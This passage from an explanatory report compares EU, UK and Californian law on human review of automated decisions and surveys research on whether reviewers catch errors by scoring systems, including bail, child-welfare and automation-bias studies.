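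The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that this one is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. It also reports that Uber has appealed, and that companies have overturned or are contesting close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Uber may end up paying much less, or nothing.

Because the authority found no human involvement at all, its decision gives little guidance to a company that has some. An earlier Dutch case is more useful. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had sued Uber after it dismissed them for alleged fraud, and in 2021 a district court accepted that a specialist team at Uber had made the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown what its employees knew or what influence they had, and thought their part might be little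 more than symbolic. On this approach, the company has to prove that its reviewers played more than a symbolic part. A draft that the Dutch authority put out for comment in March 2025 is consistent with this. According to PPC Land, reviewers should have real authority to overrule the algorithm under the draft, and should use that authority when a case calls for it.

### The UK's more permissive rules

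The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework that relies on safeguards.

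A British lender no longer needs the contract exception, explicit consent or a special law to refuse the translator automatically. Those restrictions now apply, in modified form, only to decisions based entirely or partly on special category data. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using her data, but it cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes and does not require organisations to weigh the effect on the individual.

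In return, the lender must give the translator four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention if she wants it, and a way to contest the outcome. These are close to the EU safeguards, but the UK applies them to a far wider range of permitted decisions. A platform in Britain today could lawfully suspend drivers by software if it used no special category data, had a lawful basis and offered the safeguards. A suspended driver would then lose income until somebody reviewed the case, which is the harm the Dutch authority objected to.

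The new Article 22A writes the threshold test into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO explained how it understands these words in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In one chapter, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it sets out what a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
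- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every person the organisation makes a decision about. Checking a sample is not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain automated. The reviewer must also be involved before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement, because neither lets anyone change a particular outcome. The ICO also expects organisations to record what the reviewer did.

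One of the ICO's examples of sufficient involvement is fairly undemanding. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO does not mention whether the manager asked for the reason. The last criterion in the list similarly concerns the data and factors the decision was based on. A loan officer who carefully rechecked two missed payments but never opened the hospital letter might argue that she had met this criterion. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, so a court could still expect more.

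The draft also narrows what counts as a decision. The ICO considers that a system makes no decision when it applies a fixed rule that a person set in advance, such as when a shop's software rejects certain payment cards. This view works for cards but is harder to apply when an organisation uses a fixed rule to judge someone's conduct. The fraud analyst's rule that would block the translator's account is as mechanical as the card rule, yet it treats an honest customer as a suspected criminal. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives an automatic freeze on a bank account for potential fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. The final guidance would help organisations with old rule-based systems if it clarified when applying a fixed rule counts as a decision.

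The guidance was not yet final in the latest available evidence. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. By July, the regulator's own schedule, ICO's *Technology*, listed the final text for "Winter 2026", though in August Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) still gave that summer as the expected date. On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

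Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will probably arrive in 2027. The code will carry more weight than guidance because, as Arnold & Porter explain, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Breaches of the underlying rules can already lead to fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

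### Employers who thought the software only advised them

The ICO also looked at how employers apply the threshold in practice. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it talked to more than 30 employers about the software they use to recruit staff. *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. The *Key findings* chapter explains that some may have wrongly classed their tools as decision support.

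Most of the tools worked early in the process, before a candidate had met anyone from the company. They scored CVs and written answers, assessed people through games and psychometric tests, or analysed what candidates said in video interviews. In one of the report's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

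A recruiter at such a company who spent only five minutes on each of the 10,000 applications would need 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks. The company bought the software to avoid this work, so it has a strong reason to let people read only the applications that score well. People then decide on the candidates near the top, while the software alone rejects those near the bottom. The ICO found the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement most noticeable when employers were turning candidates down.

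Employers who believed they were making human decisions had not put the legal safeguards in place. They often gave candidates only general information about the tool or a link to the supplier's privacy policy. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. It did not name employers or tools, count how many candidates lost their chance through an automated decision, or look for people who had been harmed. A group of about thirty volunteers cannot show how common the mistake is among British employers. But volunteers may well be more careful than other employers, so the fact that so many of them got the classification wrong suggests that the problem is widespread.

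As Arnold & Porter point out, the UK rules bind the organisation that uses the output to decide about a person, even if it bought the software from someone else. In the EU, after the *SCHUFA* judgment, the company that produces a score can be responsible too.

### The incentive to add a token reviewer

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes two lawful routes for an employer. The employer can accept that its process is automated and provide the safeguards, which means paying to inform candidates and to carry out any reviews they request. Or it can redesign the process so that people are meaningfully involved, which means paying somebody to read the applications.

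The employer's third option is to have someone click "confirm" on each rejection and treat the process as human decision-making. This costs less than either of the other options, because the employer avoids paying for staff to read the files and, unless someone examines the process closely, for the safeguards. The candidate is worse off than under open automation, because no person has considered her application and she has not been told of an automated decision that she could challenge.

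The law treats a decision with a token reviewer as solely automated, and the employer is in breach if it fails to provide the safeguards. Such breaches are hard to detect. The candidate would normally learn about the automated decision from the notice that the employer owes her, but an employer that has classified its process as human doesn't send one. A regulator who inspects the log sees only that someone confirmed each rejection, and would have to ask how long the reviewer spent on each file, what information the reviewer had and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software.

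Human review can become superficial without an employer planning it. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* notes that many organisations that claimed to include human review, and so to fall outside the rules, carried it out inconsistently or superficially. An employer may begin with careful reviewers and then receive twice as many applications, leaving them less time for each one. The employer has no incentive to check whether the review is still meaningful, because finding that it isn't would bring new duties.

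The incentive to add a token human reviewer depends on what the organisation avoids by doing so. In the EU, a finding that a decision is solely automated can make it unlawful unless an exception applies, so a token reviewer appears to keep the whole process lawful. In the UK, for ordinary data, a token reviewer only spares the organisation from having to provide safeguards. The UK reform may therefore make companies more willing to admit that software decides, which would give the people affected more notice than they get under a strict rule that companies avoid. This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has yet measured whether companies respond this way. For special category data, such as a candidate's health record, the UK has kept the stricter conditions, so companies still have a stronger reason to avoid having their decisions classed as solely automated.

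A legislature can reduce the incentive to add a reviewer by choosing a different test for when the law applies. Colorado's law applies when the technology materially influences a decision, whether or not a person reviews it, so adding a reviewer gains the company little. But the law then also covers many decisions that people really do make themselves with a score in front of them, including those of an officer who reads every letter.

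Meaningful human involvement is harder to establish when software makes a chain of decisions. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports the ICO's view that organisations must assess the whole workflow. A person who approves one step may not have been meaningfully involved in the result.

### Duties to provide oversight under the AI Act

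The EU's AI Act starts from the system and its use. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, among them assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

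- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

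Article 26 places a matching duty on the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A bank would not comply if it gave the task to a junior officer who had little time for it and was not allowed to depart from the system's score.

These duties apply whether the AI system makes the decision or only helps a person make it, so adding a token reviewer does not take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk category. The Act makes an exception for systems that do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exception does not cover any system in the listed areas that profiles individuals, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. Most scoring of borrowers and applicants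 involves profiling.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to review each decision. A bank could let its system refuse loans on its own while a trained employee monitors it and can stop it or reverse a refusal. That might satisfy the AI Act, but each refusal would still be solely automated under the GDPR and would have to fall under one of its three exceptions. For remote biometric identification, however, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to some police, migration and border uses where it would be disproportionate under the law.

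The Act also gives some rights to the people affected. Anyone who uses a high-risk system in one of the listed areas to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on such a system's output can generally demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision.

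The Act has gaps that the GDPR does not. Its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so it would probably not cover the arithmetic of a scheme like Robodebt. Its high-risk category for credit assessment also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties would therefore apply to the model that scores the translator's loan application, but probably not to the one that freezes her account.

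None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU had planned to start with the listed uses in August 2026, but it postponed the duties in the separate omnibus law on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

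Article 14 requires a supplier to make an override possible and to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not set a minimum rate at which overseers have to catch errors. Research on reviewers' performance is needed to tell whether people who know about the bias resist it.

### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions on matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

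As in Europe, the rules do not apply to a decision with sufficient human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An officer who ignored the hospital letter would fail this test if the letter was relevant, even if he had studied the score carefully.

If the technology replaces human judgement, the business has to give notice before using it. People can ask how it worked and what result it produced in their case, and they can opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out in several situations, for example if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. European law gives people no general right to opt out before the decision, but it requires the business to have a legal ground for automating it.

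On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers must involve a person from the start, whereas a UK employer could often automate the decision and offer a review afterwards.

A ban on sole reliance still leaves room for a manager to sign whatever the system proposes. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, included a provision meant to address this. When an employer relied primarily on the software, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and gather and review other relevant information. A duty to gather evidence is easier to check than a duty to think independently, because it leaves documents behind. An inspector can see whether the file contains a supervisor's account of an employee's late arrivals, even without knowing how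 carefully the manager read it.

### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the human must be able to do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score on which the recipient draws strongly | Reconsider the decision on request and change it | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a way to contest the decision, and an explanation of the logic |
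| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Reconsider the decision on request and change it | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU, from December 2027 for listed uses) | A high-risk use of AI, whether or not a person makes the final decision | Understand and monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Under Article 86, an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a significant adverse decision |
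| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Where the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out, review the decision and overturn it | Notice, information on the logic and the result, and an opt-out or, in some cases, a human appeal |
| SB 947 (California) | An employer's use of an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Take part in the decision, so that it does not rest on the system alone | A decision that does not rest solely on the system's output |

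## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A bank can give its loan officer the training, time and authority that the law requires and still find that her review makes its decisions worse. She may miss some of the system's errors and override some of its correct outputs. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each.

### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The errors she misses make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f. The error rate after her review is therefore:

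e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the bank's system decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 500 of them wrong, or 5 per cent. The officer corrects half of these errors but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions. She leaves 250 errors in place and adds 285, so the bank ends up with 535 wrong decisions, or 5.35 per cent, which is 35 more than it would have had without her review.

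Review lowers the error rate only if the expression above is smaller than e. Multiplying it out gives e − ed + (1 − e)f < e, which simplifies to:

ed > (1 − e)f

The left side is the share of cases in which she removes an error, and the right side is the share in which she adds one. The condition is equivalent to d/f > (1 − e)/e, which means she must be more than (1 − e)/e times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. For a system with a 5 per cent error rate, she must be more than 19 times as likely.

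| System's error rate (e) | Correct outputs for each error | Highest f at which a reviewer who corrects half the errors breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21.4% |

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the bank replaces its model with a better one, an officer whose changes used to improve decisions may start to make them worse, even though she works exactly as she did before.

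A reviewer who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones overrides both at the same rate, so d equals f. Her overrides reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time. In Michigan, 85 per cent of the fraud findings that the MiDAS system made without human involvement were wrong. If staff had tossed a coin to decide whether to override each one, the share of wrong outcomes would have fallen to 50 per cent.

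The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If a benefits agency sends only refusals to a reviewer, she corrects wrongful refusals but introduces wrongful payments. With the bank's numbers, she would add 285 wrongful payments for every 250 wrongful refusals she removed, so her review would still reduce total harm if a wrongful refusal did more than 1.14 times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

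An organisation cannot calculate d or f from its log without knowing which outputs were correct. The bank's log records the officer's 535 overrides, but not that 285 of them were mistakes. A much better officer, who corrected 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrode only 0.9 per cent of the correct outputs, would also have made about 535 overrides but left only about 135 wrong decisions.

### What do pooled experiments show?

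Researchers seldom report d and f separately. They usually compare the performance of people alone, the system alone, and people who can see the system's output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the loan officer does.

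The results are given as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that experiments with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. A company selling decision-support software can truthfully cite the gain, but the loss matters more to a bank deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that is already accurate.

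People working with the AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better at the task than the AI, but they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one of the experiments, people added to the AI's errors on one task and reduced them on another. It used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. Per 100 reviews, the AI alone made 27 errors and the people who used it made 31, so their overrides added four more errors than they removed. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Per 100 birds, errors fell from the AI's 27 to 10, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors, or 63 per cent.

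Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This fits the formula, since someone who knows birds well can have both a high d and a low f.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. Reviewers could detect errors without achieving synergy, so comparing their joint performance with that of the better of the two, person or system, may set too high a standard. However, when the system is the better performer, the comparison is with the system without a reviewer. A loss of 0.54 then means that the people's mistaken overrides outweighed the errors they caught.

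The results also varied widely, and about 98 per cent of the variation in the comparison with the better performer reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average therefore cannot predict how a particular lender's officers will do. The type of task explains some of the variation. The combination did worse than the better performer by 0.27 when people had to choose between fixed options, as they do in most consequential decisions. It showed a small gain, which could be due to chance, when people created something such as a text or an image. Whether the AI explained its output or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

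Most of that research predates the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found the same pattern, although almost none of the studies overlapped with the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

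This evidence about reviewers is weaker than its size suggests. It combines decision tasks with creative work, and measures of accuracy with measures of other outcomes such as speed, so the 0.35 does not measure how well people check a language model's decisions. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In this newer set, AI improved people's results over working alone by more when it came with explanations. That does not establish that explanations help people catch errors, because a persuasive explanation can also improve results by making people more likely to follow a good system.

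### Which outputs do reviewers override?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in hiring and lending, two areas where the AI Act will require human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

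The applicants were 528 members of the public. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and received money that they could either keep or partly return to a lender. The researchers trained models to predict applicants' performance from their characteristics. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the versions or no advice, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

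Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were still influenced by the generic AI's bias. Those who worked without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. A high override rate therefore does not prove that reviewers are filtering out a system's biases, because they may be overriding the wrong cases. In the centre's own summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough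 to prevent discrimination.

Some of the professionals may have noticed the bias and followed the generic AI's advice for the money. Their pay depended on performance, and in the researchers' tests the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91 against 85 per cent for hiring. The experiment therefore measures willingness to give up earnings for fairness as well as the ability to spot discrimination. Employers face the same conflict, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

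Reviewers may also override the system selectively, based on what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied this "selective adherence" among public officials in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023). Gaudeul and colleagues list the paper among several on people relying more on AI when it supports their existing views. Selective adherence makes d differ between groups of applicants. An officer who corrects 80 per cent of the errors against applicants she finds credible, and 20 per cent of the errors against the rest, has an average d of 50 per cent if both groups suffer the same number of errors. That average does not show how little protection the applicants who most need a fair reviewer get.

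A wrong output can also make an expert less accurate than she would be alone. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. An employer therefore cannot estimate d from how accurate its staff are without the system.

### A judge with a risk score

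In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial on real bail decisions. A judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit money. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime, based on age and nine factors from their criminal history. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

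*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

In an analysis of 1,891 cases, seeing the score changed the judge's decisions very little. The judge released 705 people on a signature in the 943 cases without the score, and 705 in the 948 cases with it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5 per cent when the judge had.

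It is harder to establish whether the decisions were more often correct. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released unconditionally. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Random assignment partly solves the problem. It made the two groups of cases alike on average, so the researchers could calculate the difference between their error rates without knowing either rate.

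Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found no significant difference between how often the judge made mistakes with the risk score and without it. The score alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved well if released. The study had no group in which the score decided alone, so this comparison rests on a calculated range of possible results.

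In the trial, the judge prevented many unnecessary bail demands that the system would have made if it had acted on its recommendations by itself. But the judge did this equally well without seeing the score, so the county gained nothing measurable from providing it. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research on judges and likewise concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

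Ben-Michael and colleagues call their data interim, and Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and uses it to develop a better way of assessing and improving such scores.

### Child protection workers who corrected the score

The clearest evidence that reviewers can resist wrong outputs comes from an accident with a risk-scoring tool at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, the tool has rated each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm, and call workers decide whether to send an investigator. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

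Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared both versions with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the screen showed as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it wrongly showed as mandatory. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated cases that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

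The workers investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk cases after the tool was introduced, so they had not simply ignored it. Their overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Their choices also seem to have improved, because 21 per cent of investigations led the agency to open a new case for the family, up from 18 per cent.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that workers knew which scores were wrong. A worker who listened to the call and read the family's records would often have reached the right decision whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind its scores, which suggests that workers corrected individual cases without noticing that the tool was faulty. Workers still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory.

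The break-even formula does not fit this case well, because it requires knowing the right decision for each family, and a "correct" label here means only that the tool calculated the score properly. Workers declined to investigate 43 per cent of the cases with a wrong mandatory label and somewhat less than 34 per cent of those with a correct one. Counting every departure from a correct label as a mistake would make f very high, but a worker may have good reason not to investigate a high-scoring family, for example because a colleague has just visited them.

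Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by measuring what happened to the children. In another American county, they randomly assigned 4,681 reports to teams of social workers with or without access to a similar score. A team of about five people discussed each report, and those with access consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

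The teams that used the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so following the score does not explain this result. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to consider things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams using it, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow decisions based on the score alone. The evidence on injuries is stronger because it comes from random assignment and from hospital records that the social workers did not write.

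### What separates the successes from the failures?

In the cases where people improved on the system, they had information it lacked. The judge had the police account, and the child welfare workers had the phone call and the original records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. In the European experiment, the researchers showed the professionals only the characteristics the AI had received. The professionals could disagree with the AI about how much an applicant's education mattered, but they had no fact that could prove it wrong. The translator's loan officer is in a stronger position if she has the hospital letter, but if her screen shows only the score and the data behind it, she is in the same position as those professionals.

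The people who did well could also do the work without the system. The Allegheny workers had learned to read case records before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work after such a tool arrives would do equally well, but their data could not answer that. The human resources professionals and bankers in the European experiment were not judging quite what their careers had taught them to judge. The human resources professionals had to guess from details such as age and income how many sums a stranger could add, and the bankers had to guess how much money a stranger would hand back in a game.

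Reviewers can spot an error more easily when it conflicts with other information they have. For example, a worker can see that a score of 3 does not fit a family with a long record of abuse. But a forecast can also be wrong without any such sign. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people can be expected to recognise a dog that software has labelled as a cat, but are less reliable at predicting which children are at risk. Similarly, a borrower with a 14 per cent chance of default may repay in full, and even a careful loan officer could not have known that when deciding on the loan.

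The share of errors among the cases a reviewer sees also matters. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Two agents, based on the models GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were right in 72.8 and 72.5 per cent of cases. To reach a target of 76 per cent, a hospital would have to send 39.2 per cent of the GPT-5.4 agent's answers to a human reviewer, but only 29.6 per cent of the Sonnet 5 agent's, probably because the Sonnet 5 agent's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. The calculation was based on an assumed level of reviewer skill, so it doesn't show how well people review the answers. But a system that can pass on a group of cases with more errors makes the reviewer's task easier. If 5 per cent of the cases are errors, a reviewer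 must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one for most overrides to be justified. If 30 per cent are errors, the reviewer need only be about 2.3 times as likely.

These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The child protection workers also had discretion, supervisors and, in the trial by Grimon and Mills, colleagues to argue with. No experiment described here varied only the reviewers' information, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributed.

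### What can laboratory tasks not show?

Researchers tend to use systems that make many errors, because otherwise participants would see too few to study. If a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a participant who sees 12 cases will encounter fewer than one error on average. The AI in the hotel and bird tasks was wrong 27 per cent of the time. A bank officer may approve correct outputs all morning before a wrong one appears, and a half-hour experiment cannot show whether she would still be looking for errors by then.

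Laboratory participants also risk very little. Bankers in the European experiment earned an average of €4.40, and a bad choice cost them a fraction of that. A hotline worker who dismisses a report may later learn that the child has died. That possibility could make the worker more careful, or more inclined to follow the score, since a decision that matches it is easier to defend. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers may treat hypothetical calls differently from real allegations. Showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the accident in Allegheny County was especially informative.

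Laboratory studies have the advantage that researchers know the right answers, such as which reviews are fake or which sums are correct. Studies of real casework have to use substitutes, such as a recalculated score or a hospital admission, which capture only part of what makes a decision right. The hospital records in the child protection trial, for instance, cannot show whether an investigation harmed a family that should have been left alone.

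For the same reason, a bank cannot apply d and f from any of these studies to its own officers. It can see which of the borrowers it accepted defaulted, but to find out how many of its refusals were mistakes, it would have to lend to some people it would otherwise have refused.

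## Why do reviewers defer to the system?

The loan officer reviewing the translator's application can open the hospital letter and approve the loan, but she may still confirm the refusal. Perhaps she trusts the score more than the letter, stopped looking for mistakes months ago because she never found any, or has only 48 seconds for each file. The remedy depends on the cause, since a course on the limits of AI won't help an officer who has no time to read.

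### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka distinguishes in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an officer refuses the translator because the screen shows "refuse". An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the system failed to detect, as when nobody examines a money launderer's account because the fraud software raised no alert.

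In one of the experiments, 80 students performed tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

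Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none, even though a glance at a gauge or the map would have shown that each instruction was wrong.

The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain their deference. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The aid raised correct responses overall from about 84 in 100 to about 89, so a manager who saw only the totals would have noticed the improvement but not the new type of error. *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, appears to report the same experiment, and Aviation Today's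 *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as a warning about cockpit design.

Professionals make errors of commission too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to make the product credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

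| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the evidence on the screen, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The results in the middle column benefited from correct suggestions, so the drop overstates the harm compared with reading alone. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice labelled as AI, not how they work with a particular product.

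Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each percentage rests on only 30 ratings, so the study cannot show whether very experienced readers in general are unaffected by false alarms or whether these few happened to be.

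The EU's AI Act relies on awareness of automation bias as a defence against it. Skitka tested a similar idea with another 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Students who had learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. An order to verify every instruction, a second person and the word "Verify" on the screen each had no significant effect. None of these measures, including the training, reduced errors of omission, which makes sense because a reminder to check instructions can't help when no instruction appears.

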